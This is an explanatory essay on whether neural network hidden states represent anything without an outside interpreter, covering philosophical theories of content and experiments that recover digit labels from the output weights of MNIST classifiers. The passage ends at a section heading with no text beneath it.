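# Intrinsic and extrinsic representation in neural networks, and the limits of reading hidden layers

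## What makes a representation intrinsic or extrinsic?

A representation is a state of one thing that stands for something else, as ink on a map stands for a coastline. Philosophers call the state (the ink) the vehicle and what it stands for (the coastline) the content. A decoder is any rule or trained model that turns a vehicle into a statement of its content. A representation is extrinsic when its content depends on a decoder from outside the system, and intrinsic when the system's own structure fixes the content, wholly or partly. Most representations that people make on purpose, such as letters, road signs and computer files, are extrinsic. This causes no trouble because the people who use them share the decoder.

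Artificial neural networks are a harder case. Training produces internal states that nobody designed but that are clearly related to the input images or sentences. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks work, want to know what these states stand for. If the states are extrinsic representations, an outsider has to supply the decoder, but if they are intrinsic, the network itself should at least narrow down what they stand for.

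Machine learning also uses "intrinsic" in two common senses that do not apply here. The word describes models simple enough to read directly, such as a short decision tree. It also appears in the "intrinsic dimension" of data, which is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the surface near which the data lie.

### A small network

Consider a network that classifies handwritten digits. It consists of units in layers, and each unit outputs one number, its activation. A layer's activations together form a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers. The input vector *x* holds the brightness of 784 pixels, from an image 28 pixels wide and 28 high. A hidden layer of, say, 50 units turns this into a second vector,

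$$h = f(Wx)$$

and an output layer turns *h* into ten numbers, one for each digit. The largest of the ten is the network's answer.

*W* is a table of weights, which are learned numbers that set how strongly one unit influences another. Row *i* belongs to hidden unit *i* and has 784 entries, one per pixel. The unit multiplies each pixel by its weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple fixed function, *f*. A common choice of *f* replaces every negative sum with zero. For example, take a network with two inputs and two hidden units that uses this *f*. If *x* = (1, 2) and the rows of *W* are (1, −1) and (0.5, 1), the sums are −1 and 2.5, so *h* = (0, 2.5). (Real networks usually also add a constant to each sum, which changes nothing below.) The digit network has 39,200 weights into its hidden layer and another 500 out of it. After training, the weights stay fixed, while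 the activations change with every image.

Training starts from random weights. A program feeds in an image, compares the ten outputs with the correct label, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this with other images many thousands of times. The layout of the image ties each input unit to a pixel, and whoever labelled the images decided which output stands for "7", but nobody decides what the hidden units stand for. The error depends only on the outputs, so a hidden unit can take on any role that helps to lower it. Which unit ends up with which role depends heavily on the random starting weights, so hidden unit 12 will generally have a different role after a second training run.

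The hidden vector *h* therefore has no official interpretation. Anyone can record its values exactly and still have no idea what it represents.

### Bits that could be anything

Computer files are the clearest example of extrinsic representation. Lässig (2025) points out in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* that a program can decode the same bit string as a JPEG image or as an MP3 audio file. Nothing in the string determines which of the two is its real content.

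A single byte is a smaller example. The byte 01000001 can be read in at least four ways, each correct under its own rules. As a binary number it is 65, and as text it is the capital letter A. As the brightness of a pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255, it is dark grey. In an 8-bit sound file, where 128 stands for silence, it represents a moment when the loudspeaker cone is to one side of its resting point.

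Even a marker that identifies a file's format depends on a convention. A JPEG file always begins with the same two bytes, and a program can use them to recognize the format only because programmers agreed beforehand on what they mean. Software without that convention would treat them as two more numbers.

Lässig puts a number on this kind of openness. Let *R* be the representation and *I* the possible interpretations of it. The ambiguity of *R* is then the conditional entropy

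$$H(I|R)$$

which measures, in bits, how much uncertainty about the interpretation remains for someone who already has the representation in full. If the byte above has four possible readings, all equally likely, its ambiguity is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. A representation that admits a single reading has an ambiguity of zero. The figure depends on the list of readings and on how likely each one is, and somebody has to draw up that list. For a file of unknown origin nobody can, so outside an experiment with a fixed set of options the formula works more as a definition than as a measurement.

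Lässig places bit strings at the most ambiguous end of the scale. This seems right for a single byte but is probably too strong for a long string. In an uncompressed photograph, each number tends to be close to the number one row later, because neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness. An analyst could notice this repeating interval, infer the picture's width from it, and print the picture. This is possible because of a pattern in the relations among the numbers, which no single number contains.

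### What relations add

Suppose a vector has 25 numbers, eight of them 1 and the rest 0. Arranged in the right order in five rows of five, the numbers show the outline of a small square, with eight 1s around a 0. The vector does not include this arrangement, so the reader has to supply it. Someone who knows that the numbers are the cells of a five-by-five picture, but not which number goes in which cell, can tell only that it is one of the 1,081,575 pictures with exactly eight filled cells. If all of them are equally likely, the ambiguity is a little over 20 bits.

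If we also have a list of which elements are neighbours, we can rebuild the grid. A five-by-five grid has 40 neighbouring pairs, counting across and down. An element with two neighbours must be a corner, one with three lies along an edge, and one with four is inside. We can place every element by working inwards from the corners, but the result may be turned or flipped, which leaves eight possible versions. A centred square looks the same in all eight, so its ambiguity falls from 20 bits to zero. A letter R looks different in each, so it keeps 3 bits of ambiguity, but it is still an R, possibly on its side or mirrored.

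The list of neighbours does part of the job that an outside decoder did for the JPEG. Structure alone fixes the shape of the pattern, but not whether the pattern is about ink, towns or anything at all. The same 25 items and 40 links could describe towns and the roads between them, with a 1 for every town that has a railway station. Philosophers disagree about how serious this gap is, and the disagreement comes up in most theories of what gives a state its content.

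For networks, "neighbour or not" is too crude a relation, so researchers usually work with degrees of similarity. They collect these in a similarity matrix, a table with a value for every pair of units or states. A common measure is the cosine. To compute it for two vectors, researchers multiply the matching entries, add up the products to get the dot product, and divide that by the lengths of both vectors. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

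The vectors *a* = (3, 4), *b* = (4, 3) and *c* = (−4, 3) each have length 5, so the cosine similarity of any two is their dot product divided by 25. For *a* and *b* it is (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96, for *a* and *c* it is (−12 + 12)/25 = 0, and for *b* and *c* it is (−16 + 9)/25 = −0.28.

| | *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| *b* | 0.96 | 1 | −0.28 |
| *c* | 0 | −0.28 | 1 |

A table of dot products is called a Gram matrix, and the table above is the Gram matrix of the three vectors after each is scaled to length 1.

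The table leaves out much of the original information. Rotating all three vectors by 90 degrees turns them into (−4, 3), (−3, 4) and (−3, −4), but the table stays the same. This suits hidden layers, where individual coordinates differ between training runs and may have no meaning of their own. The table preserves the relational structure, which is the pattern of similarities without the items' names or order.

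That pattern can be enough to recover missing labels. Suppose the table has lost its labels and its rows and columns have been reordered. Anyone with a labelled copy can still identify vector *b*, because it is the only one with similarities of 0.96 and −0.28 to the other two. The method fails with only two vectors, because the table then contains a single similarity, which does not change when the vectors are swapped.

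One can build such a matrix from a network's activation vectors, one for each input, or from its rows of weights, one for each unit. The activation matrix shows which inputs the network treats alike, while the weight matrix can be built without any inputs. Lässig uses the weights, on the hypothesis that internal relations can determine content without an outside interpreter.

### Where the distinction comes from

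In 1970, long before large neural networks existed, the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman proposed a second-order isomorphism between the mind and the world. An isomorphism is a match of structure, item for item and relation for relation. In a first-order isomorphism, each internal state would resemble the object it represents, so the state for a square would itself be square. In a second-order isomorphism, the similarities among internal states match the similarities among the objects they represent. The state for a square need not be square, but it should be closer to the state for a rectangle than to the state for a taste.

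In their study, people compared the shapes of fifteen American states, once from the names alone and once from drawn outlines, and the two sets of judgements largely agreed. This agreement in reported similarities fits the idea that remembered shapes are related to one another in the same way as seen ones, but it doesn't show where the internal states are or what they consist of.

*Second order isomorphism*, a later reinterpretation of the theory, objects that people usually understand it as a static set of representations and the similarities among them. It proposes giving the internal representations and relations an active role, so that a collection of these units can carry out analogy tasks. The underlying concern is that a relation might exist in a system without doing anything there, and a sharper version of this concern is discussed below.

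The terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" go back to the psychologist Stephen Palmer, who set out a general theory of representation in 1978. His account has two worlds, a represented one and a representing one, each made up of objects and the relations among them. To specify a representation, one must state what both worlds are, which aspects of the represented world are modelled, which aspects of the representing world do the modelling, and how the two worlds correspond. Dirlich, Freksa and Furbach (1983) state the resulting distinction in *A Central Problem in Representing Human Knowledge in Artificial Systems*. A representation is intrinsic when a representing relation "has the same inherent constraints as its represented relation", and extrinsic when the structure of the representing relation is arbitrary and that of the represented relation is not.

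Three sticks can represent the heights of three people, with longer sticks for taller people. If the first stick is longer than the second and the second is longer than the third, the first must be longer than the third. Nobody has to add that as a rule, because length and height are both transitive. The same kind of facts can also be written as sentences, such as "Ann is taller than Ben" and "Ben is taller than Cara". Nothing about written sentences prevents someone from adding "Cara is taller than Ann", so keeping the list consistent requires a rule from outside it.

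Dirlich and colleagues applied the distinction to artificial intelligence using a puzzle from a non-verbal intelligence test. The puzzle shows a three-by-three pattern of fields, each with a black square somewhere inside it, and the field at the lower right is missing. A person can find the missing piece by looking, but a symbolic program first needs coordinates for every field and for each black square within its field. It must then establish that the two pairs of coordinates match in all eight complete fields before it can infer that the missing black square belongs at the lower right of its field. On this account, extrinsic media are very general but poor in structure, so somebody has to spell out every relevant relation. Dirlich and colleagues call the step from intrinsic to extrinsic representation poorly understood, and treat this as one reason why feeding human knowledge into machines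 was so difficult. Interpretability researchers attempt a similar step when they turn a vector of activations into an English sentence.

Palmer's distinction overlaps with the one about decoders but is not the same. The sticks are intrinsic by Palmer's test, yet they could equally well stand for ages or salaries, and someone has to say which, because the test concerns the logic of a relation and does not settle what the relation is about. Distances between activation vectors pass the test fairly easily because they obey the same rule as distances between places on a map. If one point lies close to a second and the second lies close to a third, the first and third cannot be far apart. Passing the test shows that activations are a suitable medium for representing similarity or location, but not that a particular network uses them that way.

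### Whose code?

Neuroscientists often say that a neuron "encodes" some property of the world. The usual evidence is a tuning curve, a graph of how strongly the neuron fires as an experimenter varies one property of a stimulus, such as the tilt of a bar on a screen. The neuroscientist Romain Brette considers "encoding" a harmful metaphor, and his argument applies to artificial networks with little change.

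Brette (2018) argues in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* that a neural code depends on details of the experiment that the neuron's firing does not carry. Suppose a cell fires twenty times for a vertical bar, but its firing may also depend on contrast, which the experimenter held constant. Outside the laboratory, twenty spikes could mean a faint vertical bar or a bright tilted one. Brette also argues that neural codes carry information only by reference to things whose meaning somebody already knows. The experimenter knows the tilt and can look up the spike count in a graph of firing against tilt, but the animal has no such graph. Its perceptual system has to build information from relations between sensory signals and its own actions, and a code with no structure cannot represent relations.

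Brette (2019), in *Neural coding*, replies to the 27 commentaries the journal printed on the article, one of which offers a good test case. Heart cells produce electrical spikes at a faster rate when a person runs faster, so an observer could estimate running speed from the spikes quite well. Hardly anyone would say that the heart represents running speed, and the commentators agree, because that would not be a "reasonable coding analysis". Brette responds that what makes a coding analysis reasonable is exactly what needs defining. A dependable correlation evidently isn't enough, since the heart's spikes correlate dependably with running speed.

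So a correlation that an experimenter can see may be of no use to the organism. De Wit and colleagues accept this in their commentary and propose that researchers ask what the brain might be able to decode from the activity, instead of what researchers can decode. Brette does not think this solves the problem. A decoder, taken literally, turns a signal back into the original message, and the brain does not turn its own activity back into degrees of tilt. If some part of the brain did, it would produce a new signal, and the question of who reads that signal would arise again.

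The objection to the word "decode" is fair, but de Wit and colleagues can drop the word and keep most of their point. They need only ask whether a difference in activity changes what later neurons do. That is an empirical question, and the answer distinguishes correlations that affect later neurons from those that don't. Brette also allows talk of codes where something like communication occurs, such as in the optic nerve, a bottleneck through which signals from the eye have to pass.

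Another commentary, by Lehky and Sereno, uses the same terms as this report. Extrinsic codes are defined by something external, as tuning curves are. Intrinsic coding consists of relations among the internal signals themselves. Lehky and Sereno look for it in populations of neurons, where the joint response of many cells is a vector in a high-dimensional space and the intrinsic code is how these vectors relate to one another. These relations form a similarity matrix like the one described earlier, with neurons as the units.

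Brette's original article also called for relations, but Brette replies that a vector has no more structure than a single number. Brette adds that it is again the observer who notices that two population responses are similar, and that the responses "do not represent the relation, they only instantiate it".

The first half of this seems right about a single vector, which is just 25 numbers when considered without its neighbours. The second half is easier to assess in an artificial network than in a brain, because every later step in the network can be inspected. Suppose the vectors *a*, *b* and *c* from the table are a hidden layer's activations for three images, and a unit in the next layer has a row of weights of length 1. Whatever the weights are, the unit's weighted sum can differ by at most 1.41 between *a* and *b*, the distance between those vectors, and by up to 7.07 between *a* and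 *c*. The similarities between the vectors therefore limit how differently the rest of the network can respond to the three images, even though no part of the network calculates or reads a similarity matrix.

The rest of Brette's objection concerns time. At least in a network without memory, the vector for one image is gone by the time the next image arrives, so the similarity between them holds between two states that never exist together. The network therefore cannot compare them, although an observer who has saved both can. By contrast, all the rows of a weight table are present at once, with or without an input, so any similarity between two rows is a fact about the network as it stands.

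## Can a network's internal states have meaning without an interpreter?

The similarities among a network's rows of weights exist whether or not anyone calculates them, but they are not yet meanings. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) ask what makes a state represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. Philosophers call an answer a theory of content. Structural theories say that content comes from a state's position among other states. Causal and functional theories say that it comes from what the state tracks and what the system uses it for. Interpretationists hold that content is whatever an ideally informed interpreter would assign. Some sceptics think that a machine's states have content only relative to an observer.

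### Meaning as position

The philosopher Paul Churchland developed a structural theory for neural networks, known as state-space semantics, from the late 1980s on. If a hidden layer has 50 units, each of its activation vectors is a point in a 50-dimensional space. Churchland proposed that points close together in this space have similar contents.

*Representation in Neural Networks* (Townsend, 2023) describes one of Churchland's examples, a network trained on 64 photographs of eleven people and 13 pictures without a face. Given photographs of strangers, it always distinguished faces from non-faces and got the sex right about 80% of the time. Its hidden space had a region for faces, divided into male and female parts. The training labels included both distinctions, so some such split was to be expected, but nobody had specified where in the space it should be.

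In Churchland's early version, each axis of the space had its own meaning. In a space for colours, for example, each axis might stand for a range of wavelengths, and a colour's coordinates would give its content. In 1992 the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected that this presupposes the sameness of meaning the theory was supposed to explain. Two people's concepts can occupy the same position only if both people have the same space, which requires the axes to mean the same thing for both. The difficulty is clear in neural networks, because two networks can have different numbers of hidden units and therefore different spaces.

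Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, argued that comparing distances between hidden states is enough, without matching the axes. Suppose red, yellow and blue lie at distances of 2, 4 and 5 from one another in a network with three hidden units, and at distances of 4, 8 and 10 in a network with eight. The two lists have a correlation of 1, so the colours form the same pattern in both networks. Rotating, shifting or enlarging either space does not change the correlation.

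Laakso and Cottrell tried this on networks that sort colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The inputs were measurements of light at different wavelengths for 627 samples, so each network yields 196,251 pairwise distances. They encoded the measurements in four ways, which they liken to species with different sense organs, and trained five networks on each encoding. Correlations between networks with the same encoding were above 0.87. Correlations across three of the encodings were above 0.8, but this is less impressive because two of those encodings were almost perfectly correlated before any training, and the third had a correlation of about 0.6 with both.

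A second experiment varied the number of hidden units from one to ten. Networks with only one or two failed to learn the task. The remaining networks that shared an encoding again agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.93, even though their hidden layers had little in common with the raw inputs. The correlation between networks with different encodings was only about 0.3, which Laakso and Cottrell attribute mostly to shorter training. The number of hidden units seems to matter very little here once a network has enough to learn the task, but the input encoding, the network's "sense organs", may matter a good deal.

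Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, replied that this answers a different question. The axes of an activation space correspond to units, while the axes of a semantic space correspond to properties such as hard or heavy. They argue that finding similar states in brains with different numbers of neurons has nothing in particular to do with meaning, and compare it to finding that jets and diesels can both be engines. They imagine two people who agree on how hard, dark and heavy rocks are. One also thinks rocks are more alive than turtles, and the other has no dimension for how alive things are. Their concepts match on every shared axis, yet it would be odd to say they have the same concept of a rock.

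By then Churchland had changed the theory. In his 1998 version, a point gets its content from its distances to the other points, and the axes need no meaning. This largely answers the rock example, because someone who thinks that rocks are alive will place them nearer to animals. But the theory provides a degree of similarity, and Fodor and Lepore argue that similarity can't replace sameness. A person who wants a diamond does not want an imitation, however similar the two may be. Their objection is fair if the goal is to explain what people do by their beliefs and desires, but it matters less to someone who only wants to know whether two hidden layers sort images in roughly the same way.

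Two other problems seem more serious for networks. *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge* argues that Laakso and Cottrell's simulations cannot deal with individuals who have learned different things about the same subject. All their networks learned the same five categories from the same samples. Their method also requires labelled points, so the researcher must already know which colour produced which activation vector. The method can show that two networks arrange the colours alike, but not that the points are about colours.

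Networks trained on the same task do not always arrange their internal states in the same way. Townsend trained a wide range of small networks and found that those sorting colours developed consistent structures, which matched human judgements of colour. In networks that recognized faces, the relations between the faces could vary from one network to another. A structural theory would imply that these networks represent the same faces differently, even when they name them equally well.

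### Relations that always exist

Any theory that relies on structure alone faces an objection that the mathematician Max Newman raised against Bertrand Russell in 1928. Russell had argued that we know only the structure of the physical world. Newman replied that a collection of things can have any structure, provided it contains the right number of things.

The proof is short. Ann is taller than Ben, and Ben is taller than Cara. Take any three hidden units, say 4, 17 and 32, and pair Ann with unit 17, Ben with unit 4 and Cara with unit 32. Now say that one unit "outranks" another when its partner is the taller person. "Outranks" has exactly the structure of "taller than", although the units' weights and activations played no part in its definition. In general, let *R* be a relation on some collection, and let *p* pair each unit with one member of that collection. Then define a new relation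 on the units by

$$R'(a,b) \text{ holds exactly when } R(p(a),p(b)) \text{ holds}$$

The two relations match by construction. The claim that *some* relation among 50 hidden units has the structure of a certain domain therefore implies only that the domain has 50 elements.

Votsis defends Russell in *Is Structure Not Enough?* and denies that Newman's argument shows that structural claims are uninformative. Most replies accept the mathematics but restrict which relations count. Bueno and Meier return to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's "founded" relations, which are real, physical relations rather than lists of pairs that somebody has drawn up.

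Kleiner, in *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science*, proposes a test for telling them apart. Suppose four colours form a ring, and each is similar to its two neighbours. Moving every colour one place round the ring preserves the structure, while swapping two neighbours breaks it. If the relation is real, something in the world should remain after the first change and disappear after the second. Kleiner admits that the test is limited because some structures do not survive any reshuffling, which happens when every element has a unique set of relations, as vector *b* did in the table of cosines above. Unfortunately, those are also the structures from which an analyst can best recover missing labels.

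The restriction is fairly easy to apply to an artificial network. The cosines and distances described earlier follow from the network's own numbers, whereas "outranks" is only a list of pairs that somebody drew up. But the network and the world outside it each contain many real relations, so a structural theory must still specify which internal relation corresponds to which external one.

A real correspondence is also not enough to make something a mind. Morgan points out that structural representations occur in plants, and concludes that they are not distinctively mental even if they are genuine representations. The usual reply is that a structure represents something only if the system uses the correspondence. A tree's rings match its past summers, but the tree does nothing with the match. This reply seems right for networks too, which would mean that whether a network's structure represents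 anything depends on how the network uses it.

### Programs in walls and rocks

An argument similar to Newman's applies to computation. In the early 1990s the philosopher John Searle remarked that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movement of the wall's molecules has the same structure as the program. If any object runs any program under a suitable description, then computation depends on the observer, and so does any meaning based on computation.

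Hilary Putnam had given a more exact version in 1988. In it, a simple machine alternates between two states, A and B, for seven minutes while a rock lies in the sun. The rock is never in quite the same physical condition twice, so we can call its conditions in the seven minutes *s*₁ to *s*₇. If we define A as "*s*₁ or *s*₃ or *s*₅ or *s*₇" and B as "*s*₂ or *s*₄ or *s*₆", the rock passes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, just as the machine does.

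The standard reply is that running a program involves more than going through one sequence of states, because the machine must also do the right thing in situations that never arise. Putnam's definition covers only the seven conditions that actually occurred, not what the rock would have done if a cloud had passed. By contrast, the digit network's formula *h* = *f*(*Wx*) gives the hidden activations for every possible image, including those that nobody will ever show it.

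David Chalmers found in 1996 that even the stronger condition is not quite enough, because an object with a clock and a dial can satisfy it for every machine without inputs. The clock guarantees that the object's states never repeat, and the other settings of the dial cover the cases that did not happen. Chalmers therefore also required the object's parts to match the parts of the program's state. If that state consists of 50 numbers, 50 separate parts of the object must carry them, and each part must depend on the others in the way the program specifies. A running neural network meets this requirement, but a rock almost certainly does not.

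In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) base their account of what it means to implement a computation on causal abstraction. A simpler algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the two can be matched so that interventions on each have corresponding effects. How much this account rules out depends on how complicated the translation between network and algorithm is allowed to be. A proof discussed below shows that without a limit on the translation, any algorithm can be mapped onto any network.

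Searle has another argument, the Chinese room, which still applies when a system really is running a program with definite rules, whether or not an observer reads the computation into it. Someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows English rules for answering Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. People outside take the answers for intelligent conversation, but the person inside doesn't understand a word. Searle concludes that the symbols have only derived intentionality, meaning that they get their content from the people who interpret them.

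Moisl (2023), in *Intrinsic Lexical Intentionality and the Mathematics of Homomorphism*, accepts Searle's argument and tries to build a network to which it does not apply. Part of the proposal is a network that learns to reproduce its input through a smaller hidden layer. Moisl trained one on the 26 letters of the alphabet, each drawn on a grid of 12 by 12 points, and found that the hidden layer grouped the letters much as the drawings did. On this view, the hidden states are about the letters, without any outside interpreter, because the similarities among the states mirror those among the letters.

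Mirroring alone would not settle what the internal states represent, since anything else with the same pattern of similarities would fit equally well. But Moisl also requires that the outside world cause the internal states and that these states cause the system's behaviour. Those two conditions determine much of what the states represent, and they belong to a different kind of theory.

### Tracking and use

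Fodor and Lepore had pressed Churchland on this point. If the redness axis gets its content from its causal connection with red things, they asked, why shouldn't the state for dogs get its content directly from dogs? If it did, structure would be unnecessary for giving the state its content.

Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022), in *What does it mean to represent?*, show that the simplest causal theory, in which a state represents whatever causes it, fails. Fire causes smoke, but smoke does not represent fire in any interesting sense. Requiring the state to also have an effect inside a larger system is not enough either. In a row of falling dominoes, the second tile falls because of the first and knocks over the third, but nobody would say that it represents the first tile to the third.

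Error is harder to explain. A coiled rope in poor light may set off the same state as a snake. If a state represents whatever causes it, then this one represents "snake or rope" and was correct both times. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) treats it as a problem any theory of representation must address. The usual solution is to say that the state's function is to indicate snakes, because indicating snakes made it useful, so it is mistaken when a rope sets it off.

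In animals, natural selection and learning can supply such functions. For the philosopher Nicholas Shea, a state has content when the system can exploit the state's relation to the world, such as a correlation or a structural match, and when exploiting that relation explains how the system came to perform its task successfully. In an artificial network, training can supply the functions. Townsend describes earlier work on networks in which Shea assigned content to clusters of activation vectors instead of single vectors. Each cluster stands for the category it is most strongly associated with. If a photograph of a cat produces a vector in the dog cluster, the network has misrepresented the photograph.

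Researchers can partly test whether a network's internal states have meaning without an interpreter. *What are representations for?* (Cao, 2022) distinguishes several meanings of "representation". Neuroscientists often mean a pattern of activity that varies with something of interest, while philosophers and psychologists tend to mean anything that plays a certain role, such as carrying information for a user. A practical test combines the two. An experimenter should be able to decode the property reliably from the state, and changing the state should change the system's behaviour accordingly.

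*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) applies both halves of the test to Othello-GPT, a language model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Researchers trained probes, small models that predict a chosen feature from activations, to identify whether each square was black, white or empty. They then edited the activations so that the probe's output matched a different board, and the model's choice of moves changed to fit that board. The edits would not have had this effect if only the researchers, and not the model, used the correlation. The heart cells discussed earlier would pass only the decoding half of the test.

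Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya propose that a system represents something only if it can discover its own mistakes, as a person does who mistakes a rope for a snake and then walks up to it. They do not think that having a function is enough. The intestines evolved to sense food and push it along, yet it would be strange to say that they misrepresent a swallowed marble as food. An ordinary feedforward network, in which signals pass once from input to output, cannot discover its own mistakes. If it has learned to judge age by wrinkles and calls a young person with painted wrinkles old, it has made no mistake "from its own perspective", because the wrinkles were there.

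This seems too strict. Training corrected the network against people's actual ages, which gives its output a standard that the painted face fails to meet. Hidden units are a harder case. If wrinkles and old age always went together in the training photographs, responding to either would have reduced the error equally, so the training history does not settle which one a unit represents. Functional theories allow for mistakes but can leave the content less definite than an English label suggests.

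On a strictly historical theory, what a state represents depends on its past. In a thought experiment by Donald Davidson, lightning strikes a swamp and by chance assembles a perfect molecular copy of a man. Swampman talks and behaves like the original but has no evolutionary or personal history, so on this theory none of his states represents anything. The equivalent for a network would be a file of random numbers that happened to equal a trained network's weights. Inspecting the weights could not show whether they came from training or chance. One may reply that function can also come from what a system does now or from its later learning, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* raises that possibility for language models.

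### Two offices with the same weights

Philosophers call content wide if it depends on a system's surroundings or history, and narrow if it depends only on what is inside the system. The best-known argument for wide content is Putnam's, from the 1970s. He imagined a distant planet where the clear liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. A person on Earth and an exact double on that planet both think "water is wet" before anyone knows any chemistry. Their heads are alike in all relevant respects, yet one is thinking about H₂O and the other about something else.

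Neural networks allow a cleaner version, because two networks can match in every weight. Suppose two offices each train the digit network described earlier. The first office photographs white chalk on a blackboard and stores bright points as high numbers. The second scans black ink on white paper and stores *dark* points as high numbers. The strokes fall in the same places in both sets, so every file in one office is identical to a file in the other. The second office also uses a foreign script in which all ten shapes are letters, and the shape 7 stands for the sound "k".

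Training uses only the numbers. Take a single unit with two inputs, whose output is the weighted sum, and give it the weights (0.2, 0.1). For the input (1, 2) it outputs 0.4. If the correct output is 1, the error is 0.6. A common training rule multiplies the error by a small step size, here 0.1, and by each input, and adds the results to the weights:

$$(0.2,\ 0.1) + 0.1 \times 0.6 \times (1,\ 2) = (0.26,\ 0.22)$$

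This calculation doesn't depend on whether a high number means chalk or ink, or on whether the correct output stands for "seven" or "k". The same is true for every weight at every step, so if both offices start from the same random weights and show the images in the same order, they end up with identical networks.

A hidden unit with large positive weights along a horizontal band near the top of the image responds to a bright bar in the first office and a dark one in the second. On a causal theory, the units in the two offices have different contents, even though nobody could tell them apart by examining their weights or activations. On a purely structural theory, they must have the same content because all their internal relations are the same.

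They share a narrow content, which is difficult to put into words. "A bar of high values" describes the numbers rather than anything in the world, and "a bar" leaves out brightness, which matters in both offices. Some philosophers therefore treat narrow content as a rule that gives a wide content once the surroundings are known. For this unit, the rule gives "bright bar" with the blackboard and "dark bar" with the paper.

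The example shows a limit on what anyone can read from weights alone. If both offices are equally likely, at least one bit of ambiguity remains in Lässig's measure, whatever the decoder. Researchers can still tell from the weights that the unit responds to a horizontal band near the top of the image and not to a vertical stroke. In practice, they usually also know where the training images came from, and can use that information from outside the network to resolve the remaining ambiguity.

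### The ideal interpreter

Interpretationists consider all the evidence, both inside and outside the system. Davidson held that what a fully informed interpreter could learn about a speaker's meanings and beliefs is all there is to learn. David Lewis asked how to work out what a person believes, wants and means from all the physical facts about them, including their surroundings and history. The answer should make the person reasonably rational, with mostly sensible beliefs for someone in that situation.

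Unlike a JPEG file, a network does not need an outside decoder for its states to have content. The ideal interpreter is a way of saying which facts fix that content, much as "what a perfect referee would see" is a way of talking about whether the ball crossed the line. An ideal interpreter would know about the two offices as well as the weights, and so would assign different contents to the identical networks.

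On this theory, no meaning can be hidden in principle, because a state's content is whatever an ideal interpreter would assign to it. Meaning can still be hidden from actual people who lack the time, data or concepts to find it.

A serious difficulty is that two interpretations may fit all the evidence equally well. This didn't trouble Davidson, who compared it to measuring temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, which give different numbers for the same temperature. The comparison works for interpretations that translate neatly into each other, but less well for "rabbit" and "undetached part of a rabbit", the philosopher W. V. Quine's example of two translations that no behaviour could separate. Lewis answered that some properties are more natural than others, and that the right interpretation uses the more natural ones. Carnap's followers give the same answer to Newman, and it has the same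 weakness, since somebody has to say what makes a property natural.

Interpretationism is also awkward for people who study networks from the inside, because it allows a system to have a belief that no particular internal state represents. *Problems of representation I* (Ryder, 2009) explains this through Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the strategy of predicting what something will do from what it would rationally do given its beliefs and desires. When its owner says "Walkies!", a Labrador gets excited and perhaps fetches its leash. It is far easier to predict this by saying that the dog believes it is about to go for a walk than by describing its neurons. For Dennett, the pattern in the dog's behaviour makes the belief real. A different brain state might produce that behaviour each time, so the dog could have the belief without any particular internal state that represents it.

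In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) argues for interpreting AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, which makes this problem pressing. A propositional attitude is an attitude such as belief, desire or a degree of confidence towards a proposition, for example that it is hot outside. Much of interpretability instead looks for features, such as a direction in activation space associated with hot weather. For Chalmers, the central challenge is "thought logging", or building systems that record all the relevant attitudes of an AI over time.

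Such a log would need more than a list of active features, because the same feature could be active when a model believes it is hot outside, wants it to be hot, or is writing a story in which it is hot. If beliefs and desires share a separable internal part that carries the proposition, as Fodor thought, researchers could look for that part and then for whatever marks it as a belief or a desire. If Dennett is right, there may be no such part, and a log would have to draw on the model's behaviour across many situations as well as its activations.

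## Can a unit's meaning be worked out from the weights alone?

The example of the two offices shows that weights don't fully determine a unit's content, but not how much they leave undetermined. Lässig tried to measure this on the digit task by asking whether someone who has a trained network, but has lost the list of which output unit stands for which digit, can restore the list from the weights.

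The motivation comes from the study of consciousness. A brain state in which someone sees a red square cannot equally well be the experience of a green square, whichever decoder an observer applies to it. If experience depends only on what is inside the brain, its content must be narrow. Lässig concludes that very low ambiguity, *H*(*I*|*R*), is necessary for a representation to be conscious but probably not sufficient. Lässig admits that the premise about experience is controversial, but the experiments don't depend on it. They test whether relations inside a network can reduce ambiguity at all, and Lässig does not suggest that a digit classifier is conscious.

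### Ten shuffled output units

The networks have 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 50 units and ten outputs. The images come from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Lässig made three groups of 1,000 networks, all from different random starting weights. The first group received no training and served as a control. The second had two passes through the training images. The third had the same training with dropout, which switches off each hidden unit with 20% probability at every training step. The two trained groups recognize digits about equally well.

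Each of the ten output units has 50 incoming weights. Lässig shuffled the units so that a unit's position no longer identified its digit, then computed the cosine similarity between the weights of every two units. This reduces the 500 weights to 45 numbers, one for each pair. Networks can be compared this way even if their hidden units are in different orders, because reordering the hidden units only changes the order in which the products in each dot product are added, which leaves the cosines the same.

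Lässig used two methods to recover the digits. The first, "geometric matching", built a reference matrix by averaging the similarity matrices of five networks whose unit order was known. For each of ten test networks, it then tried all 3,628,800 ways of assigning ten digits to ten units and kept the one that brought the test matrix closest to the reference. The second was a learned decoder, a small transformer (the type of network behind large language models). Lässig trained it on 800 networks to identify the digit of one chosen unit from the similarity matrix, then tested it on 200 others.

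### Matching three units by hand

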